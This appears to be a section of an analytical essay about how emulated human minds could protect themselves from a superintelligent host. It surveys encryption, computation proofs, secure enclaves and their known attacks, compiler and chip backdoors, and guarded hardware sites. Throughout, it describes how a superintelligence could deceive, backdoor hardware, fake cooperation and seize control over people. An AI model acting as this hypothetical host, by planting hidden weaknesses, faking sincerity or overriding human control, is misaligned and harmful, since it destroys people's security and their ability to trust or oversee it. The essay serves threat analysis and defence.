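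If a superintelligence is stronger than every government, nobody can make it respect an emulated person's claim to a computer. If it also makes the computers, it would not have to search for a security flaw as an outside attacker would, because it could design in a hidden way to get access. Better security would still protect emulated people from other thieves, but not from the maker. Open software would also help less, because publishing a program doesn't reveal what the chip does when it runs.

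A designer who does not operate the machines has less power. If a superintelligence designed the chips but a government ran them in its own building with no outside connection, the superintelligence could not send new commands. It could use only what it had built in beforehand, such as a fault that appears after a certain date. The worst case for the emulated person is a host that also designed the hardware. Even ordinary hacking might be enough to take control of an emulation, though. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of a shared science-fiction project, expected a highly capable AI to find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an upload. That is a hobbyist's guess, but it agrees with what Eckersley and Sandberg say about a world in which attackers have the advantage.

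### Whether biological people would be safer

Biological people would also depend on a superintelligence if it ran the farms, the hospitals and the police. Someone might conclude that emulation adds no risk, because a superintelligence powerful enough to seize every data centre could presumably also kill biological humans, for example by releasing an engineered disease or letting the food supply fail.

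In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski offers a way to compare the two kinds of dependence. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which one person is vulnerable to another if the first lacks something they need to flourish, only the second can provide it, and the second is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree, so people are less vulnerable if they have more independent suppliers, if the need is less important, or if rules limit the supplier's freedom to refuse.

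On this measure, biological people would usually be less vulnerable. Nobody supplies the air, and a superintelligence would have to do something drastic to make it unbreathable. People can store food for months and grow some of it themselves, so they would have weeks to respond if deliveries stopped. They could organise their own policing, though probably not as well. Medicine is the closest parallel to emulation, since someone with diabetes may depend on a few insulin factories. An emulated person needs a working computer at every moment, and the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported only a few hundred people, even if used for nothing else. Moving to another host would require free hardware there and the present host's cooperation.

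Emulated people would be safer in some ways. No disease could infect them, and a stored copy would survive a power cut or a fire. If people they trusted kept backups in several countries, an enemy would have to find and destroy every copy to kill them permanently. But each backup would also be another copy that a thief could run.

Whoever runs the hardware would have powers over emulated people that nobody now has over biological ones. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child on condition that it grows up with an undetectable implant. A man named Balthasar would control the implant, and could use it to alter the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or to kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept the offer if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy making others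 suffer. If people are mostly self-interested, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

A superintelligence might be able to put such implants in biological people, which would remove much of the difference. But it would have to physically reach each person and operate on them without anyone noticing or resisting, whereas a host has the equivalent of the implant from the moment the emulation starts.

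The claim that emulation adds no risk is most convincing if the superintelligence simply wants humans dead, since it would kill emulated and biological people alike. If it is reliably benevolent, neither group has much to fear, though people who could be sure of that would have less need to match it. Emulation adds the most risk if the superintelligence wants something from people that it can't get by killing them, such as their labour, their secrets or their signature on an agreement. It could get labour and secrets from copies of an emulated person, and it could edit an emulated delegate until she was willing to sign.

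The host of an emulated delegate could do her side more harm by altering her than by killing her. If she died, her side would know that something had gone wrong and could withdraw from the talks, but if the host altered her, she might come home and sincerely recommend the treaty.

A host could also make an emulated person suffer for much longer than a human body could survive. When the person's mind began to fail, the host could restore an earlier state and start again, and it could run many copies at once. A year of experience would cost $200 million or more on H100s, which would discourage most human hosts, but cheaper hardware would make the cost less of a deterrent. For some people this possibility alone would be a good reason to stay biological, even if they thought it very unlikely.

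Chomanski also considers the objection that adults often make themselves vulnerable, for example by making friends or boarding a plane. He replies that they choose to do so and are usually less dependent than a sim would be, whereas nobody asks a newly created sim for its consent. He thinks a sim's position is closer to a small child's, except that it may last for the sim's whole life. Someone who volunteered for scanning would have consented, which answers part of his worry. But a passenger's dependence ends when the plane lands, and a volunteer whose brain was destroyed by the scan would have no body to return to.

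### Keeping emulated people safe for others

A host could use these powers without being cruel. Bradley and Saad argue that making a digital mind safe for everyone else could easily involve serious wrongs. In their story, governments ban more advanced AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and by 2080 a company called OpenMind sees emulation as the most promising route to AGI. It builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, starting from something like their average. At first her thoughts are incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she is in a state resembling a dream or psychosis, and after about another million she can think clearly.

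OpenMind then tries to make her safe and useful. When she has thoughts it doesn't want, it makes her afraid or anxious until she stops having them. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. It prevents her from improving herself and makes her dislike examining her own values. Like the operators in Shulman's proposal, it also returns her to the states in which she works best. For many office tasks, that means believing she has just come back from a holiday.

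Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political say. They add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer harms that humans can't imagine. They want developers to delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that decent treatment is impossible.

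OpenMind could reply that it gives Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most people who buy meat choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that had happy lives. They also argue that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, and that giving pleasure to one copy does nothing for a copy OpenMind has deleted. Or the company might say that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that every company can make this argument, so it helps to create the race that the companies fear. Emma's consent would not solve the problem either, because the process that shapes her willingness to consent begins before she can give it, and the tests work only if she doesn't know about them.

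The argument applies only partly to emulated people. Emma is a blend of thousands of brains, and much of her suffering comes from the effort to turn that blend into a working mind with acceptable values. A faithful emulation of one adult would already have values, and that adult could have agreed to the tests before the scan. Emma's ordeal would also need far more hardware than exists. One stage gives her about 10 million years of experience in just under two years. Even at 3.6 times human speed, this would take about 1.4 million copies running at once and some 60 billion H100s, a thousand times the number expected by the end of 2026. But builders would probably produce faulty versions of a real person before they got one right, and those versions might suffer as Emma does.

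The conflict would be sharpest for delegates, because the people they represented would want proof that nobody had corrupted the delegates. Hidden tests, constant monitoring and regular resets to an approved state would help provide it, but Bradley and Saad count deceiving, monitoring and resetting Emma among the ways OpenMind wrongs her. A volunteer could agree in advance to hidden tests without knowing when they would happen. After enough resets, though, the delegate might no longer want to continue, and resetting her to a time when she was still willing would erase her objection.

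A superintelligence that hosted emulated people who might one day resist it would have similar reasons to test and correct them. It could defend each measure as a safety precaution, and it could limit their abilities, as OpenMind limits Emma's, so that they never became intelligent enough to match it.

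## Could emulated people gain control of the hardware they run on?

An emulated person would need three kinds of protection from a host. Secrecy means the host can't read the person's mind, integrity means it can't alter the mind unnoticed, and availability means it can't switch the person off.

Cryptography could in theory provide secrecy and integrity even on an enemy's machine, but not availability, because an encrypted program still stops when the power goes off. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on secure processors, accepts that availability "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch".

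### Running an encrypted mind

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data it can't read. An emulated person might use it as follows.

1. Someone the person trusts encrypts the numbers that describe the person's brain, keeps the secret key, and sends the encrypted numbers to the host.
2. The host adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers. The encryption has a special structure, so decrypting the result gives the sum or product of the original numbers.
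3. The host runs the whole brain model as a long series of these additions and multiplications.
4. The host returns the encrypted result, and the holder of the key decrypts it.

The mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a hypothetical case in which someone runs an encrypted brain state for a simulated year. Decrypting the result would give the brain as it would be a year later. Kun (2026), a developer of Google's software for this kind of encryption, explains in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that the computer running the program gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between, unless someone has broken the cryptography. The protection comes from mathematics, so it would hold even on chips that a superintelligence had designed.

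Encryption would stop a host from finding a delegate's secret minimum by questioning copies of her. The host could still run copies, but it couldn't read their answers. The holder of the key would have to decrypt no more than one answer to each offer, or the host could keep searching using the decrypted answers.

Encryption also wouldn't keep a mind secret from a superintelligence that had already seen it unencrypted, as it would have if it traced the neurons and wrote the brain model. Even if the mind was secret when it was encrypted, a superintelligence could store the encrypted person and might eventually break the encryption, since nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard.

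### What encryption would cost

In today's leading method, each encrypted multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance. When the allowance runs out, the host has to refresh the encrypted numbers with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall overhead by running the same AI models with and without encryption on one H100.

| Model | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Slowdown |
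|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, a small image classifier | 0.003 seconds | 0.62 seconds | About 200 times |
| BERT-Base, an older language model | 0.007 seconds | 36 seconds | About 5,000 times |
| Llama-3-8B, reading a prompt of 128 tokens | 0.03 seconds | 370 seconds | About 12,000 times |

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same time for Llama with its own software, 366 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since cut this to 94.5 seconds, still about 3,000 times the unencrypted time.

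Special chips may reduce the slowdown from computing on encrypted data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel claims that its chip does the basic operations of encrypted computing 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) reports that encrypted work takes more than 100,000 times as long as unencrypted work on ordinary processors. If Intel's gains carried over to whole programs, encrypted work on Heracles would take at least 20 to 90 times as long as unencrypted work on a server processor. But an H100 ran unencrypted Llama 50 times faster than a server processor in Jayashankar's tests, so encrypted work on Heracles would take at least 900 to 4,700 times as long as unencrypted work on an H100.

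A slowdown of 1,000 is a fairly optimistic assumption for the next few years. One emulated person on 20,000 H100s would then need

20,000 × 1,000 = 20 million

chips to think at the same speed, about as many as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. A person with all their synapses would need 44 million. Without the extra chips, someone who would otherwise think at normal human speed would take almost three years to live through one day.

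Running an encrypted person would probably take even more computing resources than that. In the Llama tests, only the user's prompt was encrypted, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) were not. An emulated person's synapses hold their memories, so the host would have to compute on encrypted synapses too. Jayashankar and colleagues also reduced the memory needed for Llama's weights from 112 terabytes to 982 gigabytes, but their compression relies on repeating patterns in unencrypted numbers.

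Encryption would also rule out the event-driven programs that make emulation practical, because a host that knew which synapses to update would know which neurons had fired. The host would instead have to update every synapse at every time step. The arithmetic alone would take 209,000 H100s to run in real time without encryption, or 209 million if encryption made it 1,000 times slower. The larger number is slightly more than the whole supply projected for the end of 2028.

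Extra chips could not remove the delay from refreshing, because each time step depends on the one before. In Jayashankar's set-up, a refreshed number can go through at most about 18 multiplications in a row, and the fastest refresh took 7.5 milliseconds on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Even if a time step needed only one multiplication after another, a second of simulated thought would take

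(10,000 ÷ 18) × 7.5 milliseconds ≈ 4.2 seconds.

Deciding whether a neuron fires would take more than one multiplication, because the method can't compare two numbers directly and has to approximate the comparison with a polynomial. At ten multiplications per step, the emulated person would run at least 42 times slower than real time.

Another question is whether an encrypted mind would be conscious. jessicata (2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that if digital computers can be conscious, so can encrypted versions of them.

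### Checking what the host computed

Homomorphic encryption does not stop a host from altering an emulated person's data. The host can change encrypted numbers without the key, for example by doubling every number that describes one brain region. It wouldn't know what it was changing, but it could damage the person.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a host could prove that it ran a program correctly. The host first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data it will use, such as the person's brain state that morning. If it later changes the data, the fingerprint will no longer match. The host then writes the calculation as a list of equations, and a checker sends random challenges to test whether the host's numbers satisfy all of them. A host that had cheated would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

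Checking takes little computation because each round of challenges halves the problem. A sum over all 170 trillion synapses would take 48 rounds, since 2^48 is about 280 trillion. Xia and colleagues report that anyone can check the resulting proof in milliseconds to seconds. The emulated person would need a friend to check it on a computer that the host didn't control.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Proving that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one prompt took almost 15 minutes on one chip. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights through training, is a better comparison for a brain that learns. Proving one step of fine-tuning took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If a host had to prove an encrypted calculation, and the slowdowns from encryption and proof multiplied, a person who runs on 20,000 chips would need 20 billion. Proving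 may get faster quickly, though. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim, which has not been peer-reviewed, that it can prove the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on a single H100.

These proofs would not give the person secrecy, because the host has to see the data to make the proof. They also wouldn't show that what the person saw and heard was true. A host could correctly calculate how a delegate's brain responds to a forged letter, and the proof would still be valid. The host could also run the delegate honestly while questioning a copy of her elsewhere.

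A method that takes much less computation is to run the same person on several hosts from the same starting state and with the same inputs. Each host publishes fingerprints of the person's state during the run. If two hosts disagree about the state at the end of a day, a referee asks for their fingerprints at midday, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. A day of experience contains 864 million time steps, so the referee needs about 30 questions to find the exact step where the two runs diverged. The referee then recomputes that step to find out which host cheated.

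Running the same emulation on two hosts and comparing the results would only double the hardware needed. This would require identical arithmetic on every machine and at least one honest host. Every host could also read the person's mind.

### Secure enclaves and their makers

Secure enclaves are the most practical protection today because the processor decrypts data inside the chip and works on it at close to normal speed. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's version, in which the chip encrypts everything it sends to memory with a key that the operator's software never receives, and detects tampering when the data comes back. When a program starts, the chip also signs a report of what it has loaded, using a key derived from fuses set in the factory. A friend elsewhere can check the signature against AMD's records, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance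 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes similar protection for Nvidia's AI chips, including encryption of the links between them. An emulated person spread over thousands of chips might therefore run inside enclaves.

All this depends on trusting the chip's maker. Asad and colleagues explain that users have to trust AMD not to have built in a backdoor, to keep its keys safe, and to write firmware (the software built into a chip) without exploitable flaws. A superintelligence that made the chips would hold the signing keys, so it could produce a valid report for a machine with no protection.

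Users must also trust whoever physically holds the machine. Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extracted secrets from enclaves using a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Other researchers combined flaws in AMD's firmware to extract the secret that an early generation of its secure chips relies on to sign reports, which would let them forge those reports. An attacker more capable than humans could presumably do such things more easily.

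The emulated people could not simply look for hidden flaws, because the software tools they would need could be compromised too. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the login program. He then made it add both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. After that, he could delete the alterations from the source code, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, yet each new compiler would still contain them. He warned that flaws would be harder to find at lower levels, down to the microcode inside the processor.

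Programmers can check a suspect compiler by translating its source code with an unrelated compiler, using the result to translate the same source again, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler. A mismatch would suggest that somebody had tampered with it. But if a single superintelligence had made every compiler and every chip, nobody would have an unrelated compiler or chip to use.

| Method | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability | What it relies on |
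|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | No | No | Unproven mathematics, and a friend who holds the key |
| Proofs of computation | No | Yes | No | Unproven mathematics, and a friend who checks |
| Runs on several hosts | No | Yes | Partly | At least one honest host |
| Secure enclaves | Yes | Yes | No | The chip's maker, and whoever holds the machine |

### Chips that humans designed and made

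Chips already in use before a superintelligence existed would be the easiest to trust, since it could not have planted anything in them. The 44,000 H100s needed for one emulated person are about 0.2 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. A hundred people would need 22 per cent, so this approach could support only a small group. Someone would have to set the chips aside in advance and keep spares to replace failures.

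Old chips would still have flaws that their human designers missed, as AMD's did, and a far more capable attacker might find them. A delegation can't protect itself by disconnecting, because it has to exchange messages with the superintelligence to negotiate. Limiting those messages to short plain text would make an attack through them much harder, but the superintelligence could still use them to persuade the delegates.

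People could also keep making chips themselves. That would work if the opponent were a rival company, but chips designed only by humans would fall further behind AI-designed ones each year. A human manufacturer would also be tempted to use AI to design its chips, which would make them harder to trust.

### Inspecting samples

Buyers who didn't trust a manufacturer could cut open some of its chips and compare the circuits with the published design under a microscope. If they destroy a randomly chosen fraction f of a batch and k chips in it contain a backdoor, the chance of opening at least one bad chip is about

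1 − (1 − f)^k.

If every chip had the backdoor, opening one might be enough to find it. If only ten in a batch of 44,000 had it, opening 1,000 chips would give a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. A 95 per cent chance would require opening about 11,400, or about a quarter of the batch. Ten compromised chips might still do a lot of damage, because an emulation passes data between all its chips.

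Inspection also shows only whether a chip matches its design. A superintelligence that wrote the design could put a weakness in it, and every chip would pass. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, too many for people to understand one by one, and they would probably need AI to explain what a circuit was for. Sampling would be useful if an AI either designed the chips or made them and humans did the other, provided that people fully understood the design. It would help little against a superintelligence that had done both.

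### Copies with rival hosts

Asad and colleagues note that customers who need availability get it by using several machines and several cloud companies. Emulated people could do the same by keeping copies with rivals. If each of three hosts had a 10 per cent chance of deleting its copy, and they acted independently, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1 per cent. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that something made all three hosts delete their copies together, the total would be

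0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1 per cent,

and adding more hosts would hardly reduce it.

Spreading copies across hosts also makes them harder to keep secret. If each of three hosts independently had a 10 per cent chance of reading its copy, the chance that at least one did so would be 27 per cent. Splitting the data among several computers can avoid this if no share reveals anything on its own. Fan and colleagues mention systems that run AI models this way. These systems need constant, heavy communication between the computers, and they keep the data secret only if the hosts don't collude. If the design needed every share, any one host could also stop the emulated person from running by withdrawing.

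This route is most promising if there are several AIs of similar ability that distrust one another. A dominant superintelligence might own every host or be able to break into them. Even rival AIs might agree to stop protecting emulated people, as governments sometimes trade away the interests of small countries.

### Ownership and guarded sites

Eckersley and Sandberg thought legal ownership of computing time would make emulation safer if owners could enforce it. Such ownership is useful only against a host that obeys courts or was built to respect the law.

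Physical possession is a stronger protection. Biological humans could run the emulated people's computers in a building they guarded themselves, with its own power supply, so that they controlled every way of switching the computers off from inside the site. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded places resist physical attacks better, because an attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. The chips alone would draw about 31 megawatts for one emulated person. Supplying that from solar panels that averaged a fifth of their maximum output would take about 155 megawatts of capacity, plus batteries for the night.

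The biological humans would in effect become the host, with all of a host's powers, but they would have less reason to abuse emulated people they had chosen as their delegates. The emulated people might still prefer to share control, for example by keeping backups with a second group of humans.

How long the site housing the hardware could hold out depends on what the superintelligence could do in the physical world. A superintelligence without robots would have to persuade or bribe a guard, which would be harder if several guards had to agree before anyone changed the hardware. One that controlled an army of robots could take the building, or cut off the supply of spare parts and wait for the hardware to fail.

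### Why the order of the steps matters

Emulated people who start on a superintelligence's machine would be weakest at first. They would own nothing and be unable to check what they see, and their host might already have read their minds. To become independent, they would need tools they could trust, then chips, a site and a power supply, and finally a way to transfer themselves to the new hardware. Until they had moved, they would need the host's permission at every step.

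Speed would help them less than it might seem. Suppose they began with a processor of 10,000 transistors that people could check by hand, and used each generation of machines to check one ten times more complex. Reaching a chip like the H100, with 80 billion transistors, would take seven generations. If each took a year, mostly for manufacturing, the programme would last seven years however fast the emulated people thought. If the host had a 2 per cent chance each month of changing its mind and stopping the programme, the chance of finishing would be

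0.98^84 ≈ 18 per cent.

A host that objected to emulated people's independence would do best to stop them early, while they couldn't resist. If it let them continue for years, that would be some evidence that it really agreed to their independence or was confident it could reverse it.

When an emulated person moves to other hardware, the old host can promise to delete its copies of them, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. A host that kept one could go on using it to rehearse negotiations with that person. The copy would become a less accurate guide as the person changed over the years, but it might never become useless.

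It would be much better for biological humans to collect the chips, build the site and test the machines before anyone scanned a volunteer. The first emulated person would then run on a computer that the superintelligence had never controlled. Healthy volunteers would lose little by waiting, and dying ones could have their brains preserved until the machine was ready. But humans would have to finish most of this before a superintelligence controlled chip manufacturing, and emulation will probably arrive after AI has become very capable. People who wanted this option would have to start buying hardware long before they knew whether emulation would work.

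### A superintelligence that wants humans to be independent

A superintelligence that wanted emulated people to be independent could remove most of the obstacles, but would have to hand over a great deal.

- It would need to supply designs simple enough for people to check in full, even though it could build much faster chips.
- Factories would have to come with the machines that make and repair their equipment, and with enough training for people to run them.
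- The emulated people would need land and a power supply that it couldn't cut off.
- They would also need years to verify all this, without having to make urgent agreements in the meantime and with protection from any less friendly AI.

Even if emulated people gained control of their hardware, it would be much slower than a superintelligence's, because people can understand only fairly simple chips. They would securely control their own minds but would not match the superintelligence's abilities.

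They would also find it hard to tell such a superintelligence from one that was pretending. Suppose they think the chances are even that their host is sincere. A sincere host would certainly offer the gifts, and a deceiver would imitate it with probability q. After receiving the gifts, they should put the chance that it is sincere at

1 / (1 + q).

If a deceiver would always make the same gift, the chance that the giver is honest stays at 50 per cent, and the gift provides no evidence. If a deceiver would make it only one time in ten, the chance rises to 91 per cent. A gift is therefore good evidence of honesty only if a deceiver would be unlikely to make it.

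A superintelligence could give people land and electricity with little sacrifice, and designs with even less, but the designs could contain a weakness. Waiting would also be a small sacrifice if it expected to exist for a very long time. A deceiver would be most reluctant to hand over something that could really restrain it, such as control of its own power supply, but it might do even that if it had a secret way to take it back. It could also make most of its gifts genuine. If people could check 95 per cent of a chip, it would put the weakness in the other 5 per cent.

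Anything the emulated people managed to verify would remain useful whatever the host's motives. For example, a chip that they fully understood and had made in their own factory would be equally safe whether or not the host was trying to deceive them. They would do better to insist on simple designs than to try to judge the host's character, because a superintelligence could easily mislead them about that.

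### A superintelligence that is indifferent

A superintelligence might keep emulated people running without caring about them, because of an old instruction or contract or because they were mildly useful. It would have no reason to spy on them or edit them, so the main dangers at first would be accidents and neglect, which ordinary backups would help with. Later, the risk would be that it found a better use for the hardware, such as running more AI.

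This kind of host might still give emulated people their best practical chance of independence, if they asked for things it no longer valued. Once it had much better chips, it might let them have an outdated data centre and tens of thousands of old H100s, which human engineers designed. Old hardware uses a lot of electricity for the computing it does, so the emulated people would need their own power supply. They would also have to ask before the chips were scrapped, and perhaps offer some small service in return.

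The superintelligence's indifference would protect emulated people only as long as their independence didn't matter to it. A few of them on old machines would be no threat, but if they started designing a rival AI, or allied themselves with one, the superintelligence might decide that switching them off was the easiest solution.

### A superintelligence that is hostile

No method of protection would work for people on a hostile superintelligence's hardware. It could refuse to run them in encrypted form or to produce proofs, and they could not force it to comply. It could also falsely tell them that they were encrypted, since the same brain model would give them the same experiences either way. Only a friend who had encrypted them before the host received them could be sure they were encrypted.

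If a superintelligence wanted something from the emulated people, it might pretend to cooperate. It could let them design chips, visit a factory and move to a new machine, all inside a simulated world that it controlled. A friend outside the simulation could visit the real site and warn them, unless the superintelligence also controlled the friend's messages.

Emulated people whom the superintelligence had never hosted would have the best chance of controlling their hardware. Some might run at a site that biological humans still held. Others might exist only as stored copies in several countries, but they couldn't think or negotiate until somebody they could trust had a machine to run them on.
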